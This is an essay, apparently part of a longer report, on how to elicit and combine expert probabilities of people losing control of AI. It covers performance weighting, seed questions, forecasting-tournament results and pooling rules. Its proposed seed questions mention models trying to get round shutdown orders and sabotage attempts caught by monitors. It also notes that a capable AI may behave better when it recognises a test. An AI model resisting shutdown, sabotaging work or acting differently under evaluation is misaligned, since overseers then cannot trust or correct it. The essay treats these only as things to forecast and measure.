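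B's ranges are three times as informative as A's, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so B's accuracy score is nearly 400 times lower. This is typical. Within a panel, information scores usually vary by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't rescue an expert who keeps missing. (The chi-square table is only approximate for ten questions. The exact chance of six or more misses is about 1 in 7,000, which is harsher on B than 0.0018.)

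One-sided errors also lower an expert's score. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values would score only 0.02 if nine of those values were above the expert's medians. Someone who consistently underestimates AI progress could get a low score in this way.

Now suppose the three experts give probabilities of 2%, 20% and 10% for loss of control by the end of 2029. Their plain average is 10.7%, but their average with the weights in the table is 3.2%. Weighting the experts by their answers to ten questions about test results lowers the panel's estimate by 70%, which is reasonable only if skill at forecasting test results is evidence of skill at forecasting a loss of control.

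### The record

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 panels, in which 521 experts gave about 67,000 judgements. Nuclear applications account for nearly 60% of the questions, and the rest cover subjects such as volcanoes, dikes and option trading. In 27 panels, the weighted combination scored better than both the equally weighted one and the best single expert. In another 15, the method gave one expert all the weight. In a panel on how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts and every combination of them scored very poorly. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the data, found no explanation, and attributed the result to the small panel and bad luck.

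Colson and Cooke found that many experts did badly in 33 later studies. Of 320 experts, 87 had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and about a third were below 0.0001. Most panels still had at least one person who did well. In one of these studies, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. On the thirteen seed questions, the best scored 0.45 and the worst about two in a billion. The method gave seven of the nine no weight. Weighting all nine equally produced almost the same median estimates, but the ranges were 34% wider on average.

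Reputation doesn't seem to be a good substitute for testing. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publications, but not performance.

The Australian Department of Defence ran a similar exercise on how many aircraft of a new type it would lose. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, reports that the typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer on 5 of 14 seed questions (36%). Averaging the nine experts' distributions with equal weights corrected this, giving ranges that contained the true answer on 13 of the 14. Weighting the experts by performance then narrowed the ranges without losing any of those 13. A round of discussion also improved the calibration of eight of the nine experts.

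Hemming and colleagues also had to exclude 11 of the 20 experts who finished that study, because those experts had looked at the sources of the answers or already knew them. Some had misread the instructions and thought the source links were background reading. An AI panel should expect the same problem.

### Do the weights work on other questions?

Most of the scores above overstate the classical model's performance, because the organisers used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weights still help on questions that weren't used to set them, and whether the method rewards experts for answering each question honestly.

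Cooke's proof about honesty applies to the long run, and ten questions are too few for that. But scoring one question at a time has a fault of its own, which *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) illustrates with two weather forecasters. Each gives 100 days a 5% chance of rain, another 100 days 15%, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The usual score, based on the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, rates the second forecaster higher. Most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would also prefer the second. But a government deciding whether a 5% risk is tolerable needs the first, whose 5% forecasts come true 5% of the time.

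Clemen's other question is harder to settle, because people consult experts when they can't observe the answer. Researchers later collected the true values of the quantities the panel was convened to estimate for only two of the 45 Delft panels. They therefore hold back some of the seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and test those weights on the questions they held back.

Clemen hid one question at a time, and performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng did the same with 28 panels, and the results favoured performance weights. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), Lin and Cheng's second analysis, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), extended to 40 panels and found no significant difference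 from equal weights. Cooke disputes some of the inputs. In *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (2016), he could not tell which Delft panels six of the first 28 were.

Cooke's better objection is that testing performance weights by hiding one question at a time is unfair to them. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast for heads is 50%. If one of the tails is hidden, the other nine tosses include more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the tail that was hidden. Hiding a head instead lowers the forecast for heads to 32%, so every test removes evidence that would have improved the forecast.

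Hiding a larger share of the questions reduces the problem:

| Test | Questions hidden | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 panels |
| Lin and Cheng | One at a time | No significant difference in 40 panels |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 tests, on 13 panels |
| Colson and Cooke | A fifth | 26 of 33 panels |

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, added 16 panels to those 33 and found that performance weights performed better in 42 of the 49. A result that lopsided would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

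The count now favours performance weights, but much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who judge success by accuracy times information, the same product that the method uses to set its weights. Their results are more modest when measured by distance from the truth. The typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.65 times that from the performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times that from equally weighted distributions. These ratios imply that the weights themselves reduced the error by only about 12%. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for whole ranges and combining those properly.

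On hidden questions, performance-weighted forecasts did better overall than equally weighted ones because their ranges were narrower, even though their statistical accuracy was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54 on average). But an expert who says that people have a 4% chance of losing control has given a single probability, with no range to narrow, so it is unclear what the main benefit of performance weights would be.

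The nearest evidence on single events is weak. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, tried the method on yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned rebel leader by a given date. Weighting slightly improved their best group's forecasts, but the improvement was not statistically significant and was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

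### Food poisoning and COVID-19

Epidemiologists have used the classical model on a much larger scale. The World Health Organization asked 72 experts, in 134 overlapping panels, to estimate how much of the disease caused by certain microbes comes from food. Many of these microbes also spread through water, soil and animals, and few countries know the split. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that each panel had between ten and fifteen seed questions, and that individual experts did worse than in most other studies. Combining the experts with equal weights raised statistical accuracy to an acceptable level but gave wide ranges, and performance weights narrowed the ranges while keeping the accuracy. Colson and Cooke suggest the experts may have done poorly because they were questioned remotely, which is a reason to interview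 an AI panel in person if the budget allows.

COVID-19 was a rare case of a new threat on which researchers could check experts' forecasts within months. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the size of the pandemic by the end of the year. Each person gave ranges that should have contained the true value 75% of the time. The experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the public's 12%, according to *How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2021). Expertise clearly helped, but the true value fell outside the experts' ranges 56% of the time, more than twice the 25% those ranges implied.

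McAndrew and Reich ran 13 surveys of infectious-disease modellers between February and May 2020. They report in *An Expert Judgment Model to Predict Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States* (2022) that an equally weighted combination of the experts' forecasts was more consistently accurate than any single expert's, although it was rarely the most accurate on a given question. Nobody has a track record on a crisis in its first weeks, so equal weights may be the only ones organisers can justify.

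### What a forecasting tournament found about AI

The closest thing to a test of this kind for AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest whose figures for 2100 appeared earlier. Between June and October of that year, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks forecast alone, debated in teams, and then read other teams' arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, give these medians for AI:

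| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups disagree most about the near future. Their median probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of 200 for 2030, but only about 8 for 2100. Months of argument, with money at stake, hardly brought them closer.

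In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions whose answers had become known, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. On AI, both had expected much slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened by mid-2025:

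| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' better results on these four questions are limited evidence for giving more weight to their higher risk estimates, because the questions aren't independent. All four depend on how fast AI improved in general, and anyone who underestimated that was likely to be wrong on every one. If we treat each group as one forecaster and assume the questions are independent, we can divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each question and multiply the four ratios. This gives odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts are the better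 guide. If the four questions amount to a single question, the odds are a little under 3 to 1.

Even those odds are about the speed of AI progress. Someone can correctly predict that AI systems will win a gold medal in mathematics and still be wrong about whether people can control those systems. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and how much existential risk they expected.

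### Why the main question gives no quick score

Scoring experts directly on their yearly forecasts of loss of control would take a great many years to separate an expert who said 4% from one who said 0.4%, because each year in which people keep control barely distinguishes between them.

If you start with even odds between the 0.4% and 4% estimates, each year in which people keep control multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4% by 0.996 ÷ 0.96, or 1.0375. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 82 years. A single loss of control would multiply the odds in favour of 4% by ten, but by then it would be too late to reweight the panel.

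Weather forecasters don't have this problem because they forecast rain every day. Hanea and colleagues note that organisers need many questions to score a forecaster reliably, even on ordinary political events. Seed questions about quantities are more efficient because an answer can be badly wrong, slightly wrong or nearly right. Ten of them were enough to expose Expert B.

### What could serve as a seed

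Cooke and Goossens recommend expert judgement for questions whose answers could be measured in principle but not in practice, such as whether a substance is toxic to humans. Nobody will test that on people, but toxicologists have results from other species, which can supply the seed questions. General-knowledge questions are not a good substitute, because a good score on them doesn't predict a good score in the expert's own field, according to Colson and Cooke.

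For loss of control, the equivalent of the animal experiments would be tests and small failures of existing AI systems. A panel might use questions like these:

| Possible seed question | Who could supply the answer | Which step it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| How long a software task will the best public model complete half the time, six months from now? | Anyone, in six months | Powerful AI arrives |
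| In what share of test runs did an unreleased model try to get round a shutdown order? | An outside evaluator | AI gets out of its developer's control |
| What share of the sabotage attempts planted by testers did a company's monitors catch? | The company, before it publishes | AI gets out of its developer's control |
| How many hours did companies take, on average, to contain last year's serious incidents? | A regulator | Nobody can then stop it |

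The panel needs at least ten questions, and they should not all depend on the same assumption. If eight of the ten are about the speed of progress, an expert with one wrong idea about speed will fail eight times, and these will count as eight separate failures in the chi-square test. Spreading the questions over the three steps reduces this problem. The organisers should also check a draft for questions whose answers panel members might already know. An employee should skip questions about her own company's monitoring, for example, and the organisers should then score everyone as if they had answered only as many questions as the person who answered fewest. Cooke and Goossens do this so that the test is equally strict for everyone.

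Animal experiments are informative because animal bodies resemble human ones. An AI's behaviour in tests is a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere, because a capable AI that recognises a test may behave better during it.

### Does skill carry over?

The argument against weighting experts on a loss-of-control panel by their scores is that the seed questions measure the wrong skill. They cover ordinary quantities a few months ahead, while people are still in control, whereas loss of control is unprecedented and may be years away. The WHO's experts were tested on quantities much like the ones they had to estimate. But an expert on AI evaluations who is very good at forecasting next quarter's results may have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a rogue system.

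Defenders have evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, took 49 panels and shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. In 20 of the panels, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. Hanea and colleagues also put each year's best forecasters in one group, which outperformed the others the following year, though the difference was not statistically significant in the year they report in detail. These findings are about skill carrying over to similar questions. Neither study tested whether skill at forecasting next quarter's results carries over to forecasting a catastrophe.

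Defenders also reply that equal weighting is itself a choice. Cooke and Goossens ask whether an expert who was confidently wrong on every checkable question should have as much influence on the rest as one who was informative and right, and it is hard to say yes. But they also write that if nobody can find seed questions relevant to the real one, the organisers should abandon performance weights and aim for something else, such as a survey of opinion.

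For loss of control, it seems better to use seed questions to find bad forecasters than to pick the best one. Someone whose 90% ranges miss the true answer six times in ten on familiar topics is unlikely to be well calibrated about 2030, but passing the test doesn't show that someone will be. The organisers can show experts their results before the final round so that overconfident ones can reconsider. If the organisers calculate weights, they should set the cutoff low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke says that the volcano specialist Willy Aspinall does this, and that it has worked well in practice although it doesn't really fit the theory. Giving one expert all the weight, as happened in a third of the Delft panels, would be hard to defend if the others estimated a risk ten times higher.

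Performance weights are easier to justify for the panel's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, because seed questions can test that skill more directly and weighting can narrow the range of dates. The organisers could publish a weighted forecast of arrival next to an equally weighted probability of losing control after arrival. They should not multiply the two, though, for the same reason that they should not multiply medians. Suppose expert A gives a 60% probability of arrival within three years and a 10% probability of loss of control after arrival, while expert B gives 20% and 50%. Multiplying each expert's own probabilities gives 6% for A and 10% for B. If A gets 80% of the weight on arrival and both count equally on the second step, the product is 52% × 30%, or 15.6%, well above either expert's own figure.

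## Combining several people's curves

Even if the organisers weight every expert equally, they still have to decide what to average, and that choice can change the answer more than the weights do.

Take three experts who each think the danger of losing control is the same every year. Ann puts the yearly hazard at 0.1%, Ben at 2% and Carl at 20%. By the end of 2036, ten years after the period starts, Ann's cumulative probability is 1.0%, Ben's is 18.3% and Carl's is 89.3%. Five simple rules give these results:

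| Rule | Ten-year risk | Hazard in 2027 | Hazard in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (average the cumulative probabilities) | 36% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Median of the cumulative probabilities | 18% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, on the cumulative probabilities | 21% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, on each year's hazard | 16% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Average of the yearly hazards | 53% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

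Depending on the method used to combine them, the same three opinions give a ten-year risk of anywhere from 16% to 53%. The last two columns show that the hazard falls by more than two thirds under the linear pool and nearly doubles under one version of the geometric mean, even though nobody on the panel expects it to change.

### What each rule takes for granted

The linear pool is what an outsider would believe if they thought one of the three was right about the whole decade but had no idea which. If 100 worlds followed Ann's hazard, 100 Ben's and 100 Carl's, people would lose control in about 1, 18 and 89 of them respectively, or 36% of the total. Carl's worlds account for more than four fifths of the losses, so the pool depends mostly on his forecast. If Ann lowered her ten-year figure from 1% to 0.001%, the pool would fall only from 36.2% to 35.9%.

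Averaging the hazards also gives each expert a one-third chance of being right, but it picks again each year which expert that is. Anyone who averages a table of yearly hazards column by column is doing this, probably without meaning to. It might make sense if each year's AI systems were so unlike the last that being right about 2027 was no guide to 2028, but otherwise it overstates the risk.

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Carl could say 3% a year or 90%, and the ten-year figure would stay at 18%. This is useful against a wild outlier like the fifth expert in the Livermore earthquake study, but less useful when the outlier may be right about a catastrophe. Medians also don't add up across years. If three experts each put 15% on a single year, one on 2027, one on 2028 and one on 2029, the median for each year is zero, but the median for the three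 years together is 15%.

For the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together and take the cube root, because there are three experts. Ann's ten-year odds are about 1 to 99, Ben's 1 to 4.5 and Carl's 8.3 to 1. The combined odds are about 1 to 3.8, or 21%. A tenfold change in anyone's odds has the same effect on the combined odds whether it happens near 1% or near 0.001%.

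That is the rule's appeal, since an expert with good reason to say one in 100,000 should have more influence than one who says one in 100. It is also a danger, because people are least reliable when they give very small probabilities, as Karger's experiment with comparison risks showed. If Ann lowered her ten-year figure to 0.001%, the combined figure would fall from 21% to 2.6%.

The geometric mean has a better record on ordinary questions. On several hundred settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it scored better than the median, and the plain average of probabilities scored worst. Those questions had dozens of forecasters each, and probably few of them disagreed as sharply as Ann and Carl.

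### Why the pooled hazard falls

In the 300 worlds, people lose control during 2027 in 20 of Carl's, 2 of Ben's and 0.1 of Ann's, or 7.4% of the total. By the start of 2036, people still have control in 99 of Ann's worlds, 83 of Ben's and 13 of Carl's. That year they lose it in about 4.5 of the remaining 196, or 2.3%. The combined hazard has fallen, even though the hazard within each expert's worlds has stayed the same, because Carl's share of the worlds where people still have control has shrunk from a third to about 7%.

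*A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with showing in 1963 that mixing groups with different constant hazards produces a falling overall hazard. The same effect occurs in clinical trials. In *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) imagine a trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered gene. Without the new treatment, carriers have a constant hazard of death of 0.5 and everyone else has one of 0.1. The hazard for the whole untreated group starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 because the carriers die sooner. They conclude that a hazard describes the survivors as a group and should not be read as each patient's risk.

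The fall also makes sense when the curves come from experts. If people still have control at the end of 2035, Carl will have given that outcome a 13% chance and Ann a 99% chance. Somebody who trusted them equally in 2026 should then trust Carl much less. So 2.3% is a reasonable estimate for that person to hold in 2036 if all they have learned is that people still have control.

The pooled curve is a very poor guide to whether the experts expect the danger to fade. A minister who sees it fall from 7.4% to 2.3% might cut the budget for safeguards from 2032, believing the worst will be over. But if Carl is right, the hazard in 2036 is still 20%, and a reader who doesn't know how the organisers made the curve can't see that possibility in it.

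The pooled hazard can fall even when every expert expects the hazard to rise. Suppose each of the three expects it to grow 5% a year, making it 55% higher in 2036 than in 2027. The linear pool's hazard still falls over that period, from 7.4% to 2.7%. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result, that the hazard of a mixture always falls at first if one group's hazard is constant and the other's keeps rising.

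### Merging outcomes and learning from evidence

Each of the two main rules has a property that the other lacks. The linear pool gives the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after averaging. Organisers get 36% for the ten years whether they average the experts' points for each year and then add up the averages, or add up each expert's points and then average the totals.

The logarithmic pool is a version of the geometric mean for more than two outcomes. For each outcome, the organisers take the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With only two outcomes (control lost by the end of 2036, or not), this is the geometric mean of odds and gives 21.0%. With eleven (one for each year, plus "not by the end of 2036"), it gives 20.3%. Pooling each year's hazard separately merges all the later outcomes into "not this year" and gives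 the 16% in the table.

Those gaps are tolerable, but the logarithmic pool's sensitivity to how the outcomes are divided is not. If the organisers split the last outcome into "lost between 2037 and 2126" and "not by the end of 2126", the pool's risk for the *first ten years* rises from 20% to 38%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Ann and Carl disagree so much about the following ninety years that the geometric means for both new outcomes are small, and rescaling then raises the probabilities of all the other outcomes. An earlier section recommended splitting the last outcome this way, so a panel that uses this rule has to fix its outcomes beforehand and never change them.

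When there are more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that meets two reasonable conditions: the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave that event, and the rule leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out this theorem, which is due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. The theorem also requires the weights in the average to be the same for every event. This rules out giving a computer-security specialist more say about 2027 and an economist more say about 2031, though that would be natural. If weights differ between events, the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%. For example, if one expert puts 10% on losing control, another puts 50% on keeping it, and each gets all the weight on that outcome, the total is 60%.

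The logarithmic pool has the other property, called external Bayesianity. If all the experts learn the same thing and agree on how strongly it supports each outcome, pooling their updated probabilities gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* shows that, under some technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property.

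A good test is to suppose that people remain in control at the end of 2035. Ann, Ben and Carl would still give hazards of 0.1%, 2% and 20% for 2036.

| Rule | Pool in 2026, then learn the news | Learn the news, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Logarithmic pool, eleven outcomes | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Dietrich and List point out that a gap like the one in the first row allows manipulation, because someone can change the result by holding back news until after the pooling.

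No useful rule respects both merging and updating. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), citing O'Hagan and colleagues, reports that no mathematical formula does. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves a closely related result in which the only rule left is to copy one expert and ignore the rest.

Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, argued that this matters less than it seems, because a pooled distribution isn't anybody's belief and so need not behave as one person's probabilities should. Others question whether respecting merged outcomes is desirable. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), Mr X asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and their answers include probabilities that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Those extra numbers can be an excellent reason to ignore one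 of the professors, but a rule that uses only the totals for each state discards them. Likewise, an AI expert's 27% by 2031 might look moderate, but the organisers might doubt it if they saw that 26 of the 27 points fell in March 2029.

For yearly probabilities of losing control, merging seems the more important of the two, because the organisers choose the boxes more or less arbitrarily and the answer shouldn't depend on them. The linear pool's trouble with updating is also simple to fix, by updating the weights along with the probabilities. If each expert's weight in 2036 is proportional to the probability she gave to people keeping control until then, pooling after the news also gives 2.3%.

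Neither linear nor geometric pooling is safe to use on separate steps, because neither preserves independence, as Pettigrew notes for linear pooling and Dietrich and List note for geometric pooling. The organisers should therefore multiply each expert's own step probabilities together first, and pool only the final curves.

### Extremizing

Sometimes the right combined probability lies outside the range of the individual ones. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each start with a much lower probability and raise it to 90% because of separate private evidence. Together the experts have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above 90%.

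Extremizing is a crude way to allow for this. The organisers raise the combined odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability away from 50%. For Ann, Ben and Carl, a power of 1.5 turns 21% into 12%, and a power of 2.5 turns it into 3.5%.

There is decent evidence that extremizing improves forecasts of ordinary events. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 questions about world politics, which some 1,300 people had answered, and an extremized geometric mean of odds scored best. But their data showed only that the best power was somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9. Across that range, the three experts' combined probability falls from 18% to 0.5%. On 899 Metaculus questions, a power of about 1.5, which the analyst picked after seeing the answers, improved the scores a little. On a slightly smaller set, a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse.

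Moving away from 50% is also odd when the event is rare to begin with. Suppose three experts start from a shared 1% chance of losing control by some date, and each then finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 5%. The group's estimate should be higher than 5%, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 5.2, and all three together raise 1% to 59%. Extremizing with a power of 1.5 instead lowers the group's 5% to 1.2%. On Metaculus, moving away from the share of questions that had turned out "yes" (36%) worked better than moving away from 50%, but nobody knows the equivalent share for loss of control.

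The 59% is right only if the experts' evidence is separate. If all three moved to 5% after reading the same leaked test results, they share one piece of evidence, and the combined probability is still 5%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) works through cases in between and finds that less extremizing is justified when a private piece of information becomes shared. In some cases the right correction is towards 50%, and sharing makes those cases more common.

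Experts on AI read the same papers, quite a few have worked at the same companies, and the panel has just spent a day discussing everyone's reasons. Ouchi (2004), in *A Literature Review on the Use of Expert Opinion*, lists shared training and work in the same field among the causes of dependence between experts, and warns that this dependence can substantially change the result.

Extremizing also distorts the timing. The geometric mean of odds for Ann, Ben and Carl gives a probability of 21% after ten years and 73% after thirty. Raising the odds to the power of 2.5 changes these to 3.5% and 93%, so a panel that disagreed widely about when loss of control would happen now appears confident that it would mostly fall between 2037 and 2056. A panel on loss of control should not extremize unless its members worked from separate evidence.

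### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

So far the organisers have averaged the probabilities that people's curves give for a chosen date. They could instead choose a probability and average the dates at which the curves reach it. Epidemic forecasters, who combine the curves of many disease models, use both methods and have thought carefully about how they differ.

Averaging the three experts' dates gives a much lower risk than averaging their probabilities. Ann's cumulative probability reaches 10% after 105 years, Ben's after 5.2 years and Carl's after about six months, for an average of 37 years. Averaging the dates at every level of probability gives another curve with a constant hazard, at 0.28% a year, and a ten-year risk of 2.8%, compared with 36% from the linear pool. The results differ so much because Carl's high probabilities contribute most of the linear pool's figure, while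 Ann's distant dates make the average date much later.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging dates should depend on why the forecasts differ. They favor averaging probabilities, which keeps the disagreement, when the forecasts are alternative accounts of the future and one of them may be right. If the forecasts are instead estimates, with random error, of a single correct forecast, averaging dates (or case counts, in their field) cancels the disagreement out.

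They tested this on a simulated epidemic. Two models assumed that immunity wears off and two that it lasts, which gave two separate clusters of likely totals for the year's cases. Averaging the case counts produced a forecast with one of its peaks between the clusters, where few outcomes would fall. Averaging the probabilities kept both clusters and scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. The worst week of the epidemic came too early for loss of immunity to matter much. For that week, the models differed mainly over how fast the disease spread, and averaging the case counts did slightly better, on 54% of outcomes. When the true speed was the average of the models' speeds, averaging the case counts did better on 71%.

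Ann and Carl are surely more like the models that disagreed about immunity. Their hazards of 0.1% and 20% are too far apart for noise to explain the difference. One of them probably thinks that advanced AI will be controllable, or is a very long way off, and the other doesn't. Howerton and colleagues warn that averaging the wrong way can underestimate extreme events and leave officials unprepared, while using the linear pool when it isn't appropriate can make them overreact.

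Averaging dates also has the same problem as asking for them, because an expert who thinks people will probably never lose control may have no date to give.

The method makes more sense for the arrival of powerful AI. Suppose two forecasters extend the same trend in AI's abilities, and one expects arrival in 2029 and the other in 2033, each give or take a year. If they differ only because they measured the trend on different tests, 2031 is a good compromise. But if one of them thinks powerful AI needs a new invention and the other doesn't, both consider 2031 unlikely.

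Epidemic forecasters can check their rules for combining forecasts against what happened, but they still haven't found a single best rule. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the linear pool tends to give ranges that are too wide for forecasts a few weeks ahead. For longer COVID-19 projections, where the individual models were more overconfident, the best method was a linear pool that left out the most extreme values. With three experts, leaving out the highest and lowest leaves only Ben's curve.

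### Should anyone average two camps?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the project Karger described, with 22 forecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after eight weeks the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The paper's definition covers extinction and a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover, so a loss of control that left most people alive and prosperous would not count. The mean of the two medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 1.7%.

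More discussion probably wouldn't have brought the two groups' estimates closer together. The sceptics had started at 0.10% and the worried participants at 25%. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, but three of those six credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk, not anything the sceptics told them.

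The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100, with the median sceptic putting the probability at 90% and the median worried participant at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group considered what usually happens to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

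There is still a good case for giving one number. A government has to decide whether to pay for a safeguard, and if it thinks the two camps are equally likely to be roughly right, its own probability is 10%, even if that looks odd to both camps. Sometimes the number is also an input to a larger calculation. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on estimating how long patients will live, says it is reasonable to show a decision maker each expert's view separately, but that carrying every view through a big model soon produces too many scenarios. If the organisers don't combine the figures, readers will settle on their own number, most likely by picking the camp they already liked.

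The two groups have equal chances only because the organisers recruited eleven people for each. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had referred the worried participants, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Equal numbers were a good design for studying a disagreement, but they are not evidence of which side is right. Using the median doesn't solve the problem, because it also depends on how many people were recruited from each side. If every sceptic had said 0.12% and every worried participant 20%, one extra sceptic would have made the panel's median 0.12%, and one extra worried participant would have made it 20%.

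A single number also leaves out what would change people's minds. For the worried group, it was mostly the results of alignment research, and for the sceptics it was the appearance of lethal technologies or of AI systems that visibly sought power.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that averages mislead whenever estimates differ by orders of magnitude. It draws on a survey of 42 people about the steps to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Multiplying their average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. The essay instead models the uncertainty in each step, which gives a best estimate of 1.6%, and it considers the risk more likely than not to be below 3%. It recommends spending more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk world or a low-risk one.

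That recommendation is sensible, but the objection to averages isn't quite right. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the risk is 1% and a 25% chance that it is 50%. The risk is probably 1%, but anyone deciding whether to accept it today still faces about a 13% chance of catastrophe, which is the average of the two risks weighted by their probabilities.

Whether to publish one number or two should depend on the decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. Both camps put the risk higher than that, so there is no need to average their estimates. One of the sceptics argued similarly that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance. Now suppose the safeguard is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%. The camps then give opposite advice. The mean of their estimates is above 5% and the geometric mean is below it, so with a single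 pooled figure the decision would depend on a choice of formula that the minister never saw. It is more honest to give both camps' figures and say that the safeguard is worth buying if the worried camp has more than about a one in four chance of being right.

### A default, and when to depart from it

A panel on loss of control should use the linear pool by default. The organisers average the experts' cumulative probabilities at each date, weighting the experts equally unless they have a good set of test questions, and calculate the yearly hazards from the averaged curve. They print each expert's own hazards beside the pooled ones and explain that the pooled hazard falls partly because the surviving worlds are mostly those where the low estimates were right. They also give the median and the geometric mean of odds. If all three methods lead to the same decision, the choice between them doesn't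 matter much.

Linear pooling is a practical choice here, though not the one the theory most obviously recommends. Dietrich and List defend it as a fair procedure, but for a combined figure that reflects the evidence they recommend geometric pooling when the experts share their information and multiplicative pooling (multiplying the probabilities, with an allowance for what everyone knew at the start) when they don't. Linear pooling also did worst of the simple rules on Metaculus. But on this subject geometric pooling puts great weight on very small probabilities that people can barely estimate, and when there are many outcomes its result depends on how the form divides them. Linear pooling's main fault is that it leans towards the high estimates, which readers can at least see and allow for.

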